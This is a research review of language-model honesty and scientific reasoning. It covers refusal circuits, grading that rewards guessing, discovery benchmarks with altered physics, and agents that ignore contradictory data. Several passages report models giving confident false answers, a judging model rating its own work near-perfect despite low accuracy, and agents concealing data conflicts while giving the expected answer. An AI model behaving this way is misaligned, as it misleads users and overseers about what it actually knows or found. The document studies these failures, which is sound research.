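Researchers have found part of the mechanism that leads language models to say "I don't know". In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Some features tracked whether the model recognised a particular athlete or film, and changing their activity changed whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. The researchers had found these features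 in the model before chat training, so that training apparently reused an existing recognition signal to control refusals.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the circuit that determines whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. The model declined by default because any question from a user activated a group of "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activated them further. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan also activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group and allowed the model to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for a question about which sport Batkin plays, the model named a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess.

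The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the information requested. The model said it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

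This evidence is good but incomplete. The researchers changed the features and saw the answers change, but the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. Knowledge also isn't the only influence on the circuit. Another study on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that telling a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features even on questions it could answer.

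In the Karpathy case, the circuit detects familiarity, much as image detectors do under the familiarity hypothesis. Recognising a name is a reasonable sign that one knows facts about the person, but a poor sign that a question is sound. The "can't answer" features are also active when the model corrects a user's premise, so objecting to a question and admitting ignorance seem to share some mechanisms. But questions with false premises usually consist of familiar parts. "Leopard", "wings" and "birds" are all well known, and so was every word in the prompt about the plucked "fellow". If familiar words alone were enough to switch off the default refusal, the model would be least likely to refuse such questions. This extension is speculative, but people make a similar error. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people answer "two" even though they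 know the ark was Noah's, because Moses is familiar and similar enough to Noah that they miss the substitution.

### Why grading rewards guesses

If models refuse by default, something must teach them to override that default so often. In the 2025 version of their argument, published with OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues explain separately how false statements originate and why they persist. They originate when a model learns to predict text. The model cannot tell true from false for some kinds of statement, such as the birthdays of obscure people, so some of what it produces will be false. False statements persist because tests reward guessing.

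Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers, and on each of the other 40 both have a 20% chance of guessing right. One always guesses and the other always abstains. On average they score as follows:

| | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 60 |
| Wrong | 32 | 0 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 68 | 60 |
| Score if each error costs one point | 36 | 60 |
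| Guessing rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 100% | 0% |

The models have the same amount of knowledge, but the one that guesses scores eight points higher under ordinary grading. A developer who picks the higher-scoring model therefore picks the one that guesses, and reinforcement learning on the same score pushes a model toward guessing. Subtracting one point for each error reverses the order, so the model that guesses scores lower.

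According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), many of the most cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Human raters can add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence beside them. This has begun on a small scale. Artificial Analysis now gives 5% of its overall index to avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, though accuracy on the same test counts for twice as much.

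### Whether better incentives would cure false premises

The case for changing incentives is strong when models lack facts. Some current models almost never guess wrongly when they don't know, others of similar ability do so half the time, and a tiny model does better than most. The problem also seems fixable when a question lacks necessary information, since reasoning models had often already noticed the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues got models to abstain more by adding an instruction that described when not to answer, without many more abstentions on answerable questions. They doubt that this fixes the underlying problem. The instruction also requires someone to list the possible faults in advance, much like giving an image detector the right negative labels.

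False premises are harder because a scoring rule works through the model's confidence, and confidence usually takes the question for granted. Suppose that errors cost three points, so that a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A user asks why a certain bridge collapsed in 1987. The model is 95% sure of the cause, assuming that there was a collapse, but the evidence for any collapse is only even. Its real chance of being right is

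0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475,

and answering would cost it 1.1 points on average. A model that never asks whether the bridge collapsed will use 0.95 and answer. The penalty gives it a reason to consider the premise only if its training includes questions like this one and marks it down for accepting them. If every training question is sound, objecting to a premise always loses points, however harshly the developer punishes errors.

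Developers can add faulty questions to the training data, and some evidence suggests that they must. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an open model called Tülu at different stages of its training. Learning from example responses and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, but made it worse when the context lacked key details. They suggest that the training data contained too few prompts of that kind. If so, caution learned on some kinds of question did not carry over to another, although the calibration account depends on this happening. A later stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced abstention.

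Passing every false-premise test would show only that a model can compare a question with what it has already learned. People who write test questions about leopards' wings know that leopards have none, and the model's framework correctly includes that fact too. When a framework fails, however, the false premise comes from the framework itself. In 1870, an astronomer might have asked how long the nonexistent planet Vulcan took to orbit the sun. Penalizing wrong answers would not have taught a model to object to that question, because the grader might have believed in Vulcan too.

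## Experiments in simulated worlds with altered physical laws

Researchers who build a simulated world write its laws, so they know them exactly, even when those laws contradict real physics. They can put a language model in a world where heavy objects fall more slowly than light ones and test whether it discovers this. The experiments differ mainly in how much the model knows beforehand. They range from giving it a room full of objects and no task to giving it a formula that contains both the familiar law and the altered one, so that it only has to choose between them.

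### Exploring a room without a task

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a framework called LongChang, which simulates a glass room containing balls, boxes and coloured floor tiles. The model receives the objects' positions and motions as numbers. At each turn it can push, throw, hold or move something, wait, or design an apparatus such as a pendulum. The prompt describes these actions and includes the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn", with no hint that the physics might be unusual.

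One of the 15 rooms follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one room heavier objects fall more slowly, in another gravity swings up and down by 30% every six seconds, and in another every third collision between the red and blue balls throws both into the air. After at most 100 turns, the model exploring the room writes a report. A second language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, compares the report with the true law and the record of the exploration. A run counts as a discovery only if the report states the whole law, including when it applies, and the exploring model's experiments support every claim.

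OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had three runs in each altered room and made a discovery in 7 of the 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models made no discoveries.

One of the rooms shows that success can depend on investigating an unexpected event. A force drives the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball began to move by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay, checked whether pushing the blue ball also reset the delay, and worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash started from the same state with the same prompt and saw a similar restart, but continued with its planned tests, much as someone before Roentgen saw a screen glow but did not discover X-rays.

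Astra could also design an experiment to decide between explanations. In a room where colliding balls swap colours, a red and a blue ball changed colour on their first collision and changed back on their second. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Astra then collided two red balls, which would both have turned blue if each ball flipped. Both stayed red, which fit an exchange and ruled out flipping.

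The gap between Astra and the other models is narrower than the headline result suggests, and Astra's clearest advantage was in supporting its claims with evidence. Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 7 of its 42 runs, against 8 for Astra, but no report from Claude Opus 5 or six other models passed the check on evidence. One unsupported claim is enough to fail a report, and Claude Opus 5 may have had more to claim because it explored for more than twice as many turns as Astra.

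Astra's reports, by contrast, were nearly all well supported, but most gave only part of the law. In one run, Astra established that two red balls attracted each other but didn't find how the attraction changed with distance or whether other red balls behaved the same way. That run scored the same as one in which the model noticed nothing. The discovery rate of 16.7% therefore understates how often Astra flagged oddities.

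Yang and colleagues then changed the conditions for Astra:

| Condition | Discovery rate | Runs out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 16.7% | 7 |
| With a task and a clue | 28.6% | 12 |
| With up to 500 turns | 14.3% | 6 |
| Without building apparatus | 4.8% | 2 |

In the second condition, the prompt asked Astra to find and verify any laws beyond ordinary physics, warned that there might be some or none, and gave a clue about the specific room. Astra succeeded in 12 runs, up from 7, but the increase could easily be chance. Even with this prompt, it failed in more than 70% of runs, so its main difficulty can't have been that it didn't expect strange physics. Allowing more turns made no difference because Astra stopped after about 40 anyway, sometimes with questions still open.

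In the room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports (36.1%), either for claiming that a law had changed or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough support. DeepSeek Flash, for example, concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled further on it. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could have explained the difference. The judge rejected none of Astra's three reports, but all three from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi K3.

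### Games with unstated rules

In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays simple video games without instructions. It receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of possible inputs, with no explanation of what the shapes are, what the inputs do or what completes a level (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). The levels of a game share the same mechanics but add new objects and constraints, so the agent has to keep revising what it has learned (*VISTA*, 2026).

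The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number first-time human players take. Unfinished levels score zero. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The two earliest figures below come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

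| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The best models' scores rose from near zero to the human level in eight months. Smaller models have not made the same gain. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scored 2.8% in October.

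Part of the rise in scores came from the software around the models. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other set-up also preserves its reasoning between turns. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depended on a special set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. The low scores of the spring and early summer were therefore partly due to forgetting, which fits Yamin and colleagues' proof that an agent needs memory to tell different worlds apart.

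Zeng and colleagues got a similar improvement by making models write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and correct the program. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games in July. The method amounts to building and testing a world model, so its success supports the structural account, at least as a guide to improving performance.

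The same model, GPT-6 Astra, found the altered law in only a sixth of its LongChang runs. One likely reason for the difference is that in ARC-AGI-3 it is clear from the start that the rules are unknown, so the player has no trusted framework that could fail. Completing a level also confirms that the player is on the right track, and a partial grasp of the rules can be enough to win, whereas LongChang's judge accepts only the complete law. R&D World adds that the games are bounded and deterministic. A score near 100% therefore shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as a person, but not how readily it would doubt familiar ones.

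### Agents that know the laws may differ

In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked to find the laws of a simulated universe and is warned at the start of every session that they may differ from the familiar laws of our own. The model places test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives slightly noisy positions and velocities. After up to 16 rounds, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts how particles move. The model passes only if the program's squared error on new trajectories is less than a tenth of their variance and a judge gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10.

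Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 11 models, passed half of the 22 worlds at least once in five attempts and 26.4% on a single attempt. GPT-5.5 passed 36.4% in five attempts and 21.7% in one. Newer models have overtaken both, but the failures of these two are informative because Wiemann and colleagues examined them closely.

The worst results came from worlds with hidden structure. In one, 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones pulled on the agent's probes. Neither model proposed in any run that anything was invisible. Claude Opus 4.7 explained the extra pull by making the visible particles' pull stronger, and GPT-5.5 invented a smooth pull towards the centre. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed it to noise and chaotic close encounters.

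Adams and Le Verrier also had to infer an unseen mass, but they already trusted the law of gravity. The models had to work out the law and the list of bodies at the same time, and the prompt warned them only about the law. That warning may have led them to blame the wrong assumption, though nobody has tested the models in these worlds without it.

In another world, the particles belonged to three hidden species, one of which repelled the probes. Across ten runs in total, the two models always assumed that every particle pulled equally. In two of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 inferred from the data that the particles differed, but dismissed the result as overfitting, a pattern that fits the noise in one dataset and will not recur. That is often a good reason to discard a pattern, but here it led the model to reject a correct finding.

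A third world shows how an early guess can lead a model to run experiments that cannot disprove it. The force in this world periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed velocities oscillating, took measurements over a longer interval, and found the cycle. In another run, which differed only in its random seed, it guessed from the particles' early motion that the force was constant. It then measured over shorter and shorter intervals, which were too brief for the force to reverse. Every result fit the guess, and the model submitted it with confidence.

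The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read the records of 50 failed runs by these two models and classify the failures. In only one run did the model fail to extract the relevant signal from the data. In 15 runs it saw the signal but drew the wrong conclusion, in 10 it came across a contradiction and did not act on it, in 8 it never considered the right kind of law, and in 16 it had the right idea but wrote faulty code. A model is not an ideal judge of its own failures. Still, the models noticed signs that something was odd much more often than they worked out the cause, which agrees with Astra's well-supported but incomplete reports in LongChang.

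Accurate predictions also did not reliably indicate understanding. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error of all the models, and its error kept falling with more experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds. Like the network that predicted orbits without using forces, it could predict the motion without identifying what caused it.

### Altered equations

NewtonBench narrows the problem further. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics and alter known equations while keeping the units consistent. An agent might find, for example, that the force between two masses no longer falls with the square of their distance. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent already knows which variables matter. The tasks contain no hidden particles that it could overlook.

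Wiemann and colleagues report that the leading models in the original study solved roughly 30% of the complex tasks, and about half as many with a little noise added. More recent scores come mostly from older or smaller models. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on medium-difficulty tasks without noise. The model recovered 37.5% of the laws when it planned its own measurements, using 43 per task. It recovered 43.1%, using 8.9 measurements per task, when a program varied one input at a time, summarised the results and then chose further measurements. The program did about as well when it picked the later measurements at random, so the benefit probably came from first varying one input at a time and from the summaries.

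Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, categorised failures by a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of them, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. To address this, they added a running record of every hypothesis and the observations for and against it, which the model must consult before it answers. Across three models, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench by up to 19.9% in relative terms over the best competing method. The record did not change the models' knowledge of physics, so some of the trouble lay in how they managed their own reasoning, as Johnson and colleagues' account of weak metacognition would predict.

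Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, compared original and altered laws directly. They took 20 sets of laws from the history of science and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of the models. Each law has an altered partner with the same inputs and the same possible experiments. Success requires recovering the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra's results were:

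| | Historical laws | Laws from 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, four observations supplied | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Altered law, four observations supplied | 0% | 9.7% |
| Altered law, Astra chooses the experiments | 1.7% | 16.7% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing familiar laws hurts a model's performance when the true law differs from them. The drop from 66.7% to zero is consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that four observations are enough for a model to recall a formula it has read many times and far too few to determine one it has never seen. The same drop would occur if memory simply stopped helping, without interfering. The altered historical laws were harder than the altered recent ones, which hints at interference, but the researchers altered the two collections in different ways.

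Another part of the experiment counts against the idea that the models cling to familiar laws. Here the task supplied a formula blending the two candidates,

prediction = (1 − *s*) × (original law) + *s* × (altered law),

and the model had to find out whether the hidden value of *s* was 0 or 1. On the laws from 2026, Astra's predictions were accurate in over 95% of runs after a single experiment, whichever law was true. It had no trouble accepting a strange law that was already among the options. Like the coin-watcher who had never considered an alternating coin, it got into difficulty when the right hypothesis was missing and it had to invent one.

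The exact-formula rule also understates the models' practical performance. When Astra received eight observations of an altered recent law, its formula predicted every hidden test value within the allowed tolerance in 65.3% of runs. Its most common failure was a formula that predicted well but had the wrong form. Zhao and colleagues say the strongest models tend to fit polynomials, flexible curves that can imitate many laws, instead of looking for a mechanism, as a physicist would.

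### How much evidence it takes to give up a familiar law

A scientist shouldn't abandon the inverse-square law of gravity because of one odd measurement, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how many it should take. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, writes the rule for a familiar law F and an altered law T, given observations *D*, as

log [P(T | *D*) / P(F | *D*)] = log [P(*D* | T) / P(*D* | F)] + log [P(T) / P(F)].

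The last term is the prior odds, and the term before it measures how much better the altered law predicts the observations. Without the logarithms, the new odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two predictions.

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the familiar law, and each independent observation is twice as probable under the altered one. After five observations, the familiar law is still about 31 times as likely as the altered law. After ten, the altered law is slightly more likely, with odds of 1,024 to 1,000. After 20, it is about 1,000 times as likely.

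Good evidence quickly overcomes even a very strong prior. If each observation favoured the altered law by 2 to 1, 20 observations would overcome prior odds of a million to one against it. The quality of the evidence matters more than the strength of the prior. If each observation favoured the altered law by only 1.1 to 1, overcoming odds of 1,000 to 1 would take 73 observations. If both laws predicted the same result, no number of observations would be enough.

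In Chauhan's experiment, Synthetic Universes, an agent built on Claude Code receives a table of measurements with neutral variable names and must find the law behind them. Half of the planned trials use a familiar law and half use a nearby variant. A program, not a language model, checks whether the agent's formula predicts new data and whether it matches the true law. Chauhan does not claim to know the prior odds inside a language model.

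In the drag trials, the resistance on a moving object is proportional to its speed raised to the power 1.6, rather than to the power 1, as in the familiar linear law. In one trial, the agent's analysis gave a best exponent of about 1.54, but the agent chose linear drag because it was simpler. The linear formula still passed the prediction test, with errors of 0.02 on the rest of the same motion and 0.08 on a new one, both under the limit of 0.10. The agent passed this test in all five drag trials but recovered the true law in only one.

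The gravity trials, in which the force fell with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, had the opposite result. A planet attracted by a single body under an exact inverse-square law follows a fixed ellipse, but with any nearby exponent its point of closest approach shifts from one orbit to the next. In one trial the agent saw this precession, rejected the inverse-square law and arrived at an exponent of about 2.30. Astronomers had found the same kind of clue in Mercury's orbit. The agent recovered the exponent in four of the five gravity trials but predicted the orbit accurately over a long time in only one of those, perhaps because tiny errors in the fitted numbers build up with every orbit.

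The odds formula may explain why the cases differ. Drag slows everything down, so different drag laws can produce similar paths, and the data may barely favour one law over the other. But precession builds up from orbit to orbit, and an inverse-square law with a single attracting body can't produce it at any strength. Choosing the simpler law was reasonable if the drag data really were that weak, but stubborn if they clearly favoured 1.54. Chauhan planned a check that would settle this for each dataset but had not completed it.

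The study is unfinished. Chauhan had attempted 23 of 60 planned trials, and only two of the completed ones used familiar laws, so the results don't allow a proper comparison between familiar and altered worlds. One of the six families of trials was also faulty. Its design was not supposed to contain a simple conserved quantity, but the agents kept finding one.

### Judges, small samples and missing people

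Language models grade much of this work. The judge in LongChang was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the two models with the most reports passing its evidence check, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna, are also from OpenAI. They may have written better reports, or the judge may have favored their style. Yang and colleagues used no human annotators, so their study doesn't show how often the judge was right. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra scored explanations, including its own. It gave itself an average of 0.99 out of 1 on altered recent laws, though it had found the exact formula for those laws in 16.7% of runs.

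In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the explanations and rated GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.7 when the agents had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds. This is some evidence against bias, since a judge that simply favoured its own model family would have been unlikely to do so. Chauhan's program avoids the risk of such bias by running a formula, but this works only for laws that a formula can express.

The samples are also small. If Astra's 42 runs in LongChang were independent, its true discovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 31%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because three runs shared each room and so weren't fully independent.

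ARC-AGI-3 is the only one of these tests with a human comparison. Nobody knows how many people, including physicists, would discover from columns of coordinates that a green ball copies the red ball's launch velocity 12 seconds later. Without a human baseline, the 16.7% result isn't enough to establish a weakness specific to machines.

### Whether simulated oddities resemble real anomalies

A real anomaly is usually connected to other facts, as Mercury's orbit was. The rule that every third collision throws two balls into the air is arbitrary, so knowledge of physics helps little in guessing it. An agent given edited biological data is in a more natural position because it can draw on what it knows about real organisms. However, LongChang's designers wrote all their laws in terms the models already understood, such as force, speed, colour and delay, so none of the rooms requires a new concept.

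The simulated effects are also far larger than many real ones. With an exponent of 2.3, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by

360° / √(3 − 2.3) − 360° ≈ 70°

per revolution. The part of Mercury's motion that Newton's theory left unexplained was 43 arcseconds per century, or about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. An exponent of about 2.00000016 would have been enough to produce it. To find an effect that small, astronomers first had to calculate the pull of every other planet and rule out errors in their observations. A simulated room contains a handful of objects and its instruments are nearly perfect, so there is much less to blame apart from the law.

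Physical laws are also altered in 14 of LongChang's 15 rooms, whereas real anomalies that overturn a law are extremely rare. An explorer that always suspected altered laws would usually be right in LongChang but almost always wrong in a laboratory. Each model had only three runs in the one ordinary room, too few to show whether it tends to suspect altered laws where there are none. If Astra raised a false alarm in half of its runs in ordinary rooms, it would still have a one-in-eight chance of raising none in three runs.

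## Whether AI research agents follow data that contradict their expectations

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked an AI agent which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a dataset from human hamstring tendon. The expected answer was PECAM1, a standard marker of those cells, but they had deleted that gene from the data. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and got full marks.

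An AI research agent can often answer questions in a well-studied field from memory, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the data. It has to rely on its experiments when it works in a simulated world with altered laws.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li took their questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark drawn from published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. A simple statistic computed from the supplied data could settle 22 of its 193 questions. For four of those, the data did not support the official answer, which left 18.

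Zhang and Li made three versions of each dataset. In the first, they shuffled the rows and columns and renamed the samples, which left the evidence intact. In the second, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting PECAM1. In the third, they reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, which made PAX7 look like the endothelial marker. The statistic for this question is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and they recalculated it for every file to confirm that the edits had worked. They also cleaned the files' metadata, because during development one agent had detected a swap from a file name left in a header.

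The same agent then ran on every version, with the same prompt and no web access. It also answered each question with no data. An agent gets credit on Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, only if it answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is missing, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

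| Model | Right with data | Right without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| Average of the Claude models | 95% | 83% | 61% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

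Shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the same agent, so chance does not explain the other changes. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer after the evidence was removed but did not say that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of the measure, which requires the agent to say that evidence is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

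### Noticing without acting

Zhang and Li describe the PECAM1 run as "noticing without acting," meaning that the agent's observations reflect a change in the data but its answer does not. After Zhang and Li removed the evidence, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the official answer. Reasoning models do much the same when they notice that a question lacks a necessary detail and then invent one.

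The question format partly explains this result. It offered no way to abstain, and the other three genes were not endothelial markers, so choosing PECAM1 by elimination was reasonable. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never on intact data. The credit they earned for the official answer fell from 77% to 31% when evidence was missing, but only from 30% to 21% when it was reversed. Reversal is therefore the better test, because the data support an answer that the agent can choose.

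Ordinary grading also discourages agents from following surprising data. The answer key stayed the same when the evidence was reversed, so a run that followed the reversed evidence nearly always scored below one that ignored it. Language models judging with the same key had the same bias. The bias disappeared only when Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer.

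Agents show a similar gap outside science. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested agents in settings that contained ready-made solutions. In one, AppWorld, the documentation described a command that returned the full solution. Agents read that description in over 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents fail to investigate unexpected but relevant information. However, some agents may have avoided the command because using it looked like cheating, so this is weaker evidence than the reversed datasets provide.

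### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might keep the official answer because it cannot analyse the data well enough to detect the change, or because what it remembers about the gene outweighs the data. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and text of ten questions about genes with a meaningless code such as G21386.

| Claude agents, ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
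|---|---|---|
| Right without data | 87% | 27% |
| Right with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follow reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Without data, the agents now did little better than guessing among four options. With data they did almost as well as before, so they could do the analysis. They also followed reversed evidence nearly every time, which suggests that memory of the named genes had been competing with the data. Replacing the names removes other clues too, and Zhang and Li don't claim that memory is the only cause. One result fits the memory explanation less well, since agents given real names followed reversals slightly more often in runs where they already knew the answer without data (62%) than in runs where they didn't (57%).

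Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Scientific papers mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned hypotheses, so they give a model trained on them few examples of when a scientist should give up an idea. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible, and later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. That is a guess, and the experiment with hidden names doesn't test it, because hiding the names removes the expectation the agent would have to give up.

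### When distrusting the data is reasonable

If one dataset shows PAX7 where every textbook would put PECAM1, a labelling error is far more likely than a new fact about blood vessels, so it is reasonable to keep the old answer. The old answer is also correct here, because Zhang and Li had swapped the values in these files.

One run shows a problem with the researchers' measure. They had moved the recorded activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the retina's rod cells, from rods to cones. Claude Sonnet 5 found the highest activity in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods based on known biology. The run counts as a failure to follow the evidence, even though the model flagged the conflict, diagnosed it more or less correctly, and gave an answer that is true of real retinas.

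The 30% of runs that kept the official answer after a reversal are therefore not all errors. But Sonnet's explanation was unusual. Most of those runs never mentioned a conflict, so someone reading their reports would not know that the data pointed to a different answer. Reasonable distrust should also depend on how implausible the data are. A shift in the proportions of different cell types, for example, is biologically ordinary and gives a scientist little reason to suspect the labels. Yet agents followed ordinary reversals like this only slightly more often than reversals overall, in 67% of runs compared with 61%.

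Agents that kept the official answer evidently noticed some problem, but in most cases they did not explain what was wrong. Each agent also had to state how far the data supported its answer. Those that kept the official answer claimed full support in only 13% of runs, against 84% for those that followed the reversal. The experiment with hidden names can't show whether the agents that kept the official answer distrusted the data or were just inattentive, because both explanations require the agent to recognise the gene.

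*Triage-PiEvo* (2026) proposes a way for agents to distrust data when that is reasonable. A single anomaly score cannot distinguish a new mechanism from corrupted data, so the proposed system decides separately whether there is an anomaly and whether to revise a principle. It makes the second decision by weighing the harm of a mistaken revision against the harm of missing a real finding. An agent designed this way could keep its view of PECAM1 and still report that the data look wrong.

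### What agents do with their own results

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied the steps agents take to reach an answer. They ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains: molecular simulation, building models of surfaces, predicting material properties, operating an atomic force microscope, planning chemical syntheses, working out molecular structures from spectra, identifying unknown ions in solution and inferring hidden circuits. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models.

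Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each relevant step in 626 of the traces (step-by-step records) as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for predefined patterns, such as a hypothesis with no link to any test. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links in a sample of 25 traces.

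Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces, meaning that they collected at least one result and never used it, whether or not it contradicted anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, had the highest rate at 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also made more tool calls, so it probably had more results to leave unused. Agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of all traces. Some of those traces contained nothing that refuted the agent's hypothesis, so the figure doesn't show how often agents ignored a refutation.

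A more direct measure is how often an agent met a contradiction and neither revised its hypothesis nor proposed an alternative. This happened in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But Claude revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of its traces. The study compares agents with an ideal of scientific method that working scientists don't always meet when a result surprises them.

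Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, checked whether agents' explanations fit their own numbers. The agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the timing of the light each produces in a simulated detector buried in ice. A muon's flash starts more sharply than an electron's. At a distance of 10 metres, 37% of a muon's photons arrive within a nanosecond of the first, compared with 17% for an electron.

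Three of the five agents given an open-ended version of the task instead measured the share of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each flash's duration. The share was 92% for electrons and 69% for the other particle, which the agents attributed to electrons producing a sharper start. The real cause was that electron flashes contained about eight times as many photons. A few late photons lengthened these flashes, so most of the light fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per flash, the difference disappeared in the agents' own data.

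Eulig found a result that held up but had a faulty explanation in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with Gemini 2.5 models. The explanation either conflicted with the agent's own data or was stated more generally than the data supported. In five of the Claude runs, the prompt had falsely stated that electrons have the larger early share of photons. All five agents checked this claim and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure and defended it by claiming, without checking, that muon photons spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own figure was 6.7.

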